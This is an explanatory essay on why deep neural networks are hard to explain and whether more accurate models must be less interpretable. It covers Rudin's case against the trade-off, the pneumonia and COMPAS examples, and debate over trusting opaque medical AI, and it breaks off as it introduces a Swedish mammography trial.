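# The opacity of deep learning: why neural networks are hard to explain, and the case for basic research into how they work

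## What is a neural network, and in what sense is it opaque?

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and a computer learns the units' numerical settings from data. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Researchers built the first artificial networks in the early 1950s (*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Scientific American, 2016), but the method became prominent only after a 2012 computer-vision contest, in which a team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used it to classify photographs far better than any other approach. People now use deep networks to steer cars, analyze medical scans and generate chatbot replies.

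The people who build a neural network can inspect every number inside it, but they can rarely say why a particular input led to a particular output. People call this the opacity of deep learning or, more loosely, the "black box" problem. It is easiest to understand by starting with a network that is not opaque.

### How a network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer converts one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the answer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the network as nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where n is the depth of the network.

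The units in a layer are its neurons, and the number a neuron puts out is its activation. To get that number, the neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple rule that bends the total. For a whole layer at once:

h = g(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases, and g is the bending rule. The usual choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

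Without the bend, a network could not do even very small jobs. Take the task of putting out 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a plain weighted sum could do it, y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c. With both inputs off the answer must be 0, so c = 0. With one input on it must be 1, so a and b are both 1. But then two inputs on give 2, where the answer should be 0. Stacking weighted sums on top of each other does not help, since the result is only another weighted sum. Two neurons with a bend are enough:

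h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2·h₂

This solution comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, a passage that Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce for their students. Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, runs all four possible inputs through it:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
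| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each part of this network is easy to describe. The neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ stays at zero unless both are on, and the output equals the count except when both are on, when it is zero. Yet even this network can be explained in a second way. The lecture notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) build the function as "either" minus "both". "Both" is h₂, and "either" is h₁ − h₂, which is 0, 1, 1, 1 down the table. Subtracting h₂ again gives the formula above. This explanation is also correct, but it relies on a quantity, "either", that no single neuron computes. The weights are not unique either, since doubling those going into h₁ and halving the one coming out leaves every output unchanged.

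### How a network learns

Nobody has to choose the −2 in that formula. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples, and sums up the errors in one number, the loss L. It then moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how steeply the loss rises as w increases, and η is a small step size. Repeating this update many times is called gradient descent.

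Suppose the small network is finished except for the weight on h₂. Call this weight v and start it at 0. Only the last row of the table involves h₂. The output there is 2 + v and the right answer is 0, so the squared error is (2 + v)². Its slope at v = 0 is 4, so a step size of 0.1 moves v to −0.4. The slope is then 3.2, and the next step moves v to −0.72. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, and after twenty steps v is about −1.98.

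The loss measures only errors, so training does not favor weights that people can understand over weights they cannot. The example is also simpler than real training because its single weight had one best value, which training would have reached from any starting point. When all the weights of a network change together, the loss has many separate low points, which is what Kang means by calling it non-convex. Where training ends up can then depend on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

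Neural networks are also opaque because of their size. In a plain layered network, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per input. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 63 years to follow one input through a billion weights, and large language models have many billions. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course, but training then produces millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording had all the weights and could compute any activation, yet they reported that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

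### Kinds of opacity

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a military Humvee by letting it observe a human driver. According to Scientific American, all went well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He had programmed the system himself and could inspect every part of it, but he found the fault only by testing it on many kinds of image and recording its responses. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

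The phrase "black box" can refer to several different problems, and Pomerleau's case helps to separate them. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot say how an algorithm reached its output. A company may keep the workings secret, the people affected may lack the training to read code, or the system may be so complex, and work in a way so unlike human reasoning, that experts with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure can address the first problem and education the second, but Pomerleau already had both access and expertise. His difficulty was the third kind, which some theorists prefer to call complexity rather than opacity because nothing is hidden.

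People still often confuse being unable to look inside a model with being unable to understand what is there. In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026), a self-described armchair researcher, objects to a conference slide that called AI systems black boxes on the grounds that nobody fully understands them. A customer who sends text to a company's model and gets text back cannot look inside it. Anyone who has the weights can examine the model layer by layer, but there is no mature science of what they find.

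Philosophers of science have also asked which properties make a network opaque, and the answer depends on what people don't know about it. Experts may be unable to say why, in general, an input leads to an output, or how the training data led to the weights. Writers on the subject have attributed opacity to five properties: networks are large, they work with continuous values, they transform those values nonlinearly, they contain internal quantities to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and they learn in small steps from examples in random order. Researchers can test one of these properties by adding it to a model that everyone finds readable, such as a short decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and seeing whether people can still read it.

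Size alone can make a model's outputs inexplicable, since a tree with a million branches is as hard to read as a network. Learning in small steps hides how the weights came about, even in a model with only two, unless every order of examples is guaranteed to lead to the same weights, as it was for v above. Continuous values, bends and unnamed inner quantities don't make a model opaque by themselves, because the two-neuron network has all of them and anyone can read it.

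However, the test considers each possible cause of opacity separately. A dictionary is also large, but it isn't opaque, because a reader can use one entry and ignore the rest. Size seems to make a system hard to understand when a single output depends jointly on a great many quantities, so how the quantities interact matters as much as how many there are.

Not knowing how a model computes is different from not knowing what it has learned about the world. Pomerleau knew the rule by which every weight changed, but not that his network relied on grass. Once he found that out, he still did not know how the neurons picked grass out of the image. Particle physicists have deliberately investigated what a network has learned by removing information about one quantity, such as a particle's mass, from the data and measuring how far the network's accuracy drops. This shows whether the network relied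 on that quantity, without anyone examining its weights. The two kinds of ignorance therefore call for different methods. For a scientist, ignorance of what the network has learned may be the more serious kind. Each symbol in an equation for a swinging spring stands for something, such as friction, but in a network only the inputs and outputs come with a meaning, and its good predictions may depend on a regularity for which nobody yet has a concept.

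### The argument that accurate networks are hard to explain

None of this yet shows that opacity is more than bad luck. The usual reason for expecting it goes like this:

1. A hard task, such as recognising objects in photographs, needs a model with many learned quantities that interact.
2. Training adjusts those quantities to reduce error and gives no reward for being readable.
3. People can follow only a few interacting quantities at once.
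4. So a network that does well on a hard task will usually be one that people cannot follow.

**Step 1 is empirical and disputed.** Lillicrap and Kording defend it by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much of what a player needs to improve. They think recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of particulars that follow from no principle. For example, a person has to learn that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. When they wrote, engineers could not easily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken networks.

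This is good evidence that no short description was known, but weaker evidence that none exists. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this and suggest that someone might look for a proof that a short description is impossible. Tic-tac-toe also shows that a problem with a huge number of possible situations can have a simple solution. The many facts about balloons show that a capable model must be large, but each fact is easy to understand alone, so they don't show that the model's contents must be tangled. Researchers also disagree about how many practical tasks are hard in this sense, since a simple model may predict just as well on some of them.

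Step 2 is true of ordinary training by construction, as the arithmetic with v showed, though engineers can change that by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. Training may still produce a readable network without rewarding readability, and only experiments can show whether it does. Neurons in a large network might come to have functions we can name, or each might serve several unrelated purposes at once (the superposition hypothesis).

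Step 3 has direct but incomplete experimental support. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports a test in which people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions. These problems can't be split into smaller ones because every variable bears on every other. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones.

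For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a small model would answer for a given input, and then what it would answer if the input changed slightly. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (a weighted sum squeezed into a probability) and tiny neural networks with three neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Participants needed only arithmetic, because a worksheet led them through each multiplication. The more operations a model required, the longer people took and the more mistakes they made. The largest of these networks were too much for them, though still tiny by any practical standard. The number of operations depends on the input as well as the model. In one decision tree the researchers use as an illustration, one input takes 17 operations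 and another takes 32. They regard the tasks as a minimum test, since a person must be able to do the sums to understand the model but may not understand it even then.

But people seldom take in complicated things one element at a time. According to the psychological review *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures*, working memory holds about four units, but each unit can stand for several others. Grouping therefore lets people hold much more in mind. Engineers understand computer chips with billions of transistors because the chips consist of blocks, and a few words can summarize what each block does.

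The conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that the quantities in a trained network do not fall into such blocks. If they do, people may be able to learn to read even an enormous network; otherwise, the limit of four or five variables applies. The steps as they stand make opacity a reasonable default expectation, but they do not prove that it always holds.

### What "transparent" can mean

Whether a model is opaque also depends on what "transparent" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers praised models as interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three senses of "transparent".

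A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always arrive at one solution. The two-neuron network is simulatable and decomposable, but it lacks algorithmic transparency because training it from scratch would not be guaranteed to reach the weights in the formula. A large network is too big to simulate by hand, and according to Lipton it lacked algorithmic transparency too.

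Simple models are not automatically interpretable. The training of a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, is well understood, but nobody can work through the calculation if there are enough inputs, and the weights no longer correspond to anything familiar if engineers have heavily processed those inputs. Even a weight with an obvious label can mislead. Lipton notes that the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. He had made a similar point in an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. One would expect sugar intake to carry a large weight in a model for diabetes, but the weight shifts to blood glucose if the model includes that too. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a large decision tree or rule list. Slack and colleagues'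 count of operations fits this, since it measures the work needed to follow a model of any type.

All three senses concern how a model works. Lipton distinguishes them from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the fact, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that mattered or by pointing to similar past cases. The words "interpretability" and "explainability" often mark this difference, although many writers use them interchangeably. In this usage, an interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output, while an explainable model comes with an explanation but may itself still be opaque.

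Post-hoc methods are attractive because engineers can keep an accurate network and add an explanation later. But the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not closely match what the network computed. Lipton's survey describes a system that gave verbal reasons for a game-playing program's moves by learning to imitate how human players had explained their own. Such reasons can sound right even if they have nothing to do with how the program chose its moves.

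The meaning of "simulatability" has since shifted in the same direction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word for how well someone who has read a model's explanations can predict its outputs. Because studies with people are hard to run at scale, researchers increasingly use language models to make the predictions. A system with many billions of weights can score well on this measure even though no one would live long enough to work through its arithmetic for a single input.

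## Does a more accurate model have to be harder to explain?

How much accuracy a model loses when it is made easier to understand depends heavily on the kind of data. This accuracy-interpretability trade-off is close to zero for many tables of measured variables, but enormous for language and general image recognition. Some tasks may need models too complex for people to follow, but that does not justify the common belief that making a model easier to understand generally makes it less accurate.

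### Where the claim comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known early version of this claim. His paper *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modelers assume a formula for how nature produced the data, often a weighted sum, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modelers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had led them to many wrong conclusions, because they rarely checked whether their formulas predicted well.

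He thought the second culture had a price, though, and he expressed it in school grades. A single decision tree got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma. His evidence included a comparison on ten data sets, in which the forest made fewer errors every time. Five of them show how much the gap varied:

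| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten ZIP Code digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest made almost three quarters fewer errors than the single tree on letters, but only about 4% fewer on diabetes. The trees came from CART, a 1984 method that Breiman helped invent. CART uses rules of thumb to choose splits and prune branches, and doesn't check whether a different tree of the same size would predict better. The comparison therefore shows that forests beat CART's trees, which may not have been the best readable models available.

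Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's commentators, had evidence against him at the time. Hoadley designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, where he had found that a points-based scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading critic of the trade-off, retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) and argues that Hoadley's result was the norm.

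In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a program on explainable AI. The announcement, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), claimed there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but cited no study that had measured it. The next day the program's manager showed applicants a graph of the idea. The graph, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), had prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. It showed about a dozen kinds of model, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

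The chart was not based on data, and DARPA's staff did not claim it was. Gunning's slide marks explainability as "notional", and Gunning and Aha called the whole chart a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Matt Turek of DARPA was still showing a version in 2021, labeled both "notional" and "circa 2016", in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. DARPA wanted the program to escape the trade-off, and used the same slides to ask for new techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping them accurate. So the chart makes most sense as a rough summary of the methods of the time, though the word "inherent" suggests that the trade-off holds for any method.

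Press coverage also set accuracy against explainability. Inverse's *DARPA Has Decided It Wants to Actually Understand A.I* described the program as a sharp departure for an agency that had put effectiveness ahead of understanding. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review went further and attributed the trade-off to the intrinsic characteristics of machine-learning models.

### The pneumonia study

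Doctors and computer scientists on a large US project had faced this trade-off in the mid-1990s. They were testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The team nevertheless rejected the network as too risky for patients and used logistic regression.

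The researchers changed course because of a result from another method they had tried, which learns readable if-then rules. One rule linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment from the people who needed it most.

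The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have been treating pregnancy as a sign of low risk without anyone knowing.

In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a model that people could read. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each patient. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their starting point was a generalized additive model, or GAM:

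g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, each x is one fact about the patient, and each f is a curve learned from data. The function g converts the probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the contributions from each fact can be added. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curves can bend, so the risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

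For example, the average risk of death in these data was about 10%, or −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and the other contributions cancel out, the total is −0.85, a risk of about 30%. A doctor can check the age curve without looking at any other curve, because the model only adds the contributions together. Caruana and colleagues then allowed a few pairs of facts to interact in a version they call a GA2M, adding terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) that people can view as heat maps. The pneumonia version used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

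They compared these models with logistic regression and with two opaque methods, random forests and boosted trees (many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it). They also ran all five on a larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths, AUC | Readmission, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
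| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M scored best on pneumonia and practically tied for best on readmission, but the comparison included no neural network. Caruana and colleagues report that the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it near 0.86, level with the GA2M. The readable model had therefore matched the network that the project rejected, but nobody had tested it against a modern one.

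The GA2M learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone who looked at its asthma graph could see it. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but they do not describe doctors using a repaired version on patients. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got care sooner. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. In the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. The project was therefore right to be cautious, since fixing asthma alone would have left other dangerous patterns in place.

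Accuracy tests could not have revealed any of this. The test patients had received the same prompt care as the training patients, so a model gained accuracy by predicting that asthmatics would survive. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. But a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different prediction. Repairing the model would probably make it safer but lower its test score, so test accuracy may not measure what users need.

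The readmission model is harder to call readable. It has more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to study in full, so Caruana and colleagues instead take three patients and show the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This works because each term can be read alone, but it would not work for a neural network of the same size.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 and became the standard statement of the case. Rudin was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. She argued that on such data, deep networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression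 or a short list of rules if analysts prepare the data well. She also criticized DARPA's chart because its axes have no units, and because it would be unfair to compare a 1984 method for growing trees with a 2018 deep network and attribute the difference in accuracy to interpretability.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

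- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The short model also needs fewer entries, so there are fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

This comparison shows that the courts were getting no extra accuracy from a secret and complicated score. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. For the broader claim, she relies on other studies that found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted many kinds of reoffending about equally well.

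If readable models are this good, why did Breiman's trees do so badly? Rudin's answer is that the methods for finding them were weak. An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimizing

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the list gains a rule only if that rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Finding the exact minimum can take impossibly long because there are so many possible lists. CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them without checking each one, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

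Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed set of data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simple models and spot mistakes in the records, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Here interpretability increased accuracy, but Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, so the example doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

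### Many models with nearly the same loss

A critic could call these examples exceptions, as Breiman did with Hoadley's. Rudin's more general argument starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one event. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He took this as a warning against treating any one model as a picture of nature. Rudin argues that a large collection of good models may well include a readable one.

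The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, and L* is the lowest loss in the collection. Suppose that the loss is the share of wrong answers, that the best model is a large network with a loss of 0.100, and that ε is 0.010. Any model with a loss of up to 0.110 is in the set. A small decision tree with a loss of 0.104 is therefore in the set, although it makes four more mistakes per thousand cases than the network. A linear model with a loss of 0.125 makes 25 more and is outside the set.

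Whether there is a trade-off in this example depends on the tolerance ε. A tolerance of 0.003 excludes the tree, while 0.030 includes even the linear model. The right tolerance depends on how much harm a mistake does, so mathematics alone can't determine it. Four extra errors per thousand may not matter when a shop recommends films, but may matter a great deal in cancer screening. A small gap can also be due to chance. With 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves an error rate near 0.10 by about 0.01 either way.

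Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves that, under a formal definition of simplicity, every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. If we account for ε, this result is compatible with Rudin's position, because the improvement can be tiny and she claims only that a simple model will often be close enough to the best.

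In her 2025 essay, Rudin gives a geometric reason to expect a Rashomon set to contain a simple model. If the set contains a complicated, wiggly curve and every curve close to it, one of those nearby curves is probably smoother. The larger the set, the more room there is for smooth curves.

She then argues that noise makes these sets large. A problem is noisy if the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they are arrested again, and no model can predict that difference from the records. When outcomes are noisy, a complex model tends to fit accidents of its training data and so does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by switching to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these models perform about equally well.

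Rudin restated the argument in a keynote in April 2026, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), from INFORMS, a professional society for analytics. She described a public competition, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Her team matched the black boxes with scoring systems short enough to fit on one slide. Most programs return a single model, and she proposed changing that. Her group has built tools that list all the near-optimal decision trees for a data set, so that a user can choose one that is fair or agrees with what experts know.

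### Objections

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) call Rudin's account incomplete and misleading. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. They define the trade-off as the claim that on *some* real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. Rudin denies that the conflict is necessary or general. Both positions can be true, and much of the dispute is about how many tasks have this trade-off.

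Their most important objection is that Rudin has not shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones must contain simple models. An invented example shows why the second point matters. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten independent switches are on, and that noise reverses the result 20% of the time, so even a perfect model is wrong one time in five. Any model that ignores even one switch can do no better than guessing, and a decision tree would need 1,024 endpoints to cover every combination. Rudin's 2025 essay does include the missing condition that simple functions must be able to approximate the complex ones well, and noise helps her case only where they can.

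Crook and colleagues add that a decision tree stops being readable if it grows large enough, which fits the worksheet experiments. Finally, they argue that a good simple model may exist but take too long to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because Rudin reports that programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. But people still have to work out which variables to put in the table, so Crook and colleagues treat time as a third quantity in the trade-off. A team with more time may be able to improve both accuracy and explainability.

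Another objection is that "simple" models may not be easier for people to understand. DARPA's chart and Rudin's argument both rest on the assumption that a small tree is easier to explain than a neural network. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with people in two real public-policy settings. They measured whether participants could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well they felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the interpretable models were no easier to explain than the black boxes. They suggest that interpretable models have explanatory weaknesses, and that extra information about a model can confuse people.

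Other experiments have had similar results. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz describe a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Participants could follow a simple model's predictions better, but they did not make better decisions with it or correct its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz urge caution about these studies because the participants are typically students or people recruited online, with no expertise in the subject, no experience with the model and little at stake.

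Using a model is also different from auditing it. The benefit in the pneumonia case came from specialists who studied the graphs and knew how hospitals treat asthma. Testing whether newcomers can anticipate an output doesn't measure that benefit. Bell and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that a short model will help its users, but a weaker reason to doubt that such a model helps experts find faults.

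### Tables, images, language and brain signals

Most of the evidence against the trade-off comes from tables of measured variables with uncertain outcomes, such as credit, reoffending and the risk of death. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in these problems. Her essay reports no new scores, but it agrees with the results from Fair Isaac, Florida and the pneumonia study. Breiman's own table partly fits this pattern. The forest gained least on diabetes, where both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time, and a great deal on letters and digits, where the right answer is seldom in doubt. Glass types are an exception, with many errors and a large gap between the two methods.

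Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the absence of noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. This explanation works well for object recognition but less well for language. Developers train language models to predict the next word, and many different words can follow the same text, so the task is noisy by her definition. Large networks are still far ahead of other methods at it. Crook and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that predicting words depends on a vast number of subtle regularities that nobody can write down as a short list of features. Decades of work with hand-made features did not produce adequate systems for language or image recognition.

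The meaning of the inputs therefore seems to matter as much as noise. A column labeled "age" is informative by itself, but a person can learn almost nothing from a single pixel, so an image model must first build useful quantities out of pixels. No model that a person could read from start to finish comes close to the best networks at general object recognition, open-ended language tasks or predicting protein structures.

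Medical images are an intermediate case. Grote and Buchholz describe a network that classifies lumps in mammograms by comparing parts of the image with typical examples it has learned, which resembles how a doctor reasons. It is nearly as accurate as the best models, and doctors can see which parts of the image it matched to which examples. But it is still a deep network, and its calculations are no simpler than those of other deep networks. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that calling it interpretable changes the meaning of the word.

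In a more striking example from the 2026 keynote, a widely used black-box model could predict breast cancer from mammograms years in advance but did not show why a particular woman was at high risk. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which nobody had recognized as a warning sign. They replaced opaque parts of the model with an explicit measure of asymmetry, and the much simpler model performed "nearly as well", according to INFORMS, which gives no scores. Whether a woman will develop cancer is uncertain, so the case fits the theory about noise even though the input is an image.

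Brain signals resemble mammograms in both respects. A single voltage reading from one electrode means little, and many of the outcomes doctors want to predict, such as a future seizure, are uncertain. Rudin's theory would then allow for a simple and accurate model, but only after someone had found the right quantities to measure, and noise in the outcomes does not identify them.

In the mammogram case, an opaque model supplied the quantity. Breiman had recommended this order of work in 2001, aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model. Grote and Buchholz suggest the same for science, where researchers could learn which parts of a complex model matter and then train a simpler one to imitate it. They note that nobody has yet tried this on AlphaFold, the network that predicts protein shapes, and expect it would be difficult.

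## Should people rely on a system that nobody can explain?

When an opaque network predicts much better than any model people can understand, good test results are often enough to justify using it if the task is well defined and the tests match the conditions of real use. The case is much weaker if those conditions change, if rare failures would do serious harm, or if nobody knows which failures to look for.

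### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a widely cited case for accepting opaque systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks a medical network should be judged like a drug, by whether careful testing shows that it works.

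He adds that medical theories are often less reliable than trial results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, but clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers also had plausible reasons to hope that beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because high-risk participants who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not.

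London wants hospitals to use a network only for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He says developers should test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards. If a network meets these conditions, he argues, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means missing more disease. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

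In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use that phrase to argue against him. They point out that a network's accuracy helps patients only if doctors use its output well. Experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, although following it would give better results, and they do so more often when the program seems opaque.

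A less accurate model could lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable model is right 90% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If their choice to follow a model has nothing to do with whether it is right, they reach the correct answer in 87.5% of cases with the opaque model and 89% with the readable one. But the opaque model would lead to more correct answers if doctors followed it more than 60% of the time, so training them to use it might be better than replacing it. Readable models also failed to improve people's decisions in some of the experiments described earlier. Hatherley and colleagues have therefore identified a real gap between a model's accuracy and its benefit, but whether interpretability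 closes that gap depends on the case.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most accurate medical AI systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients. A large Swedish trial has since provided some. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

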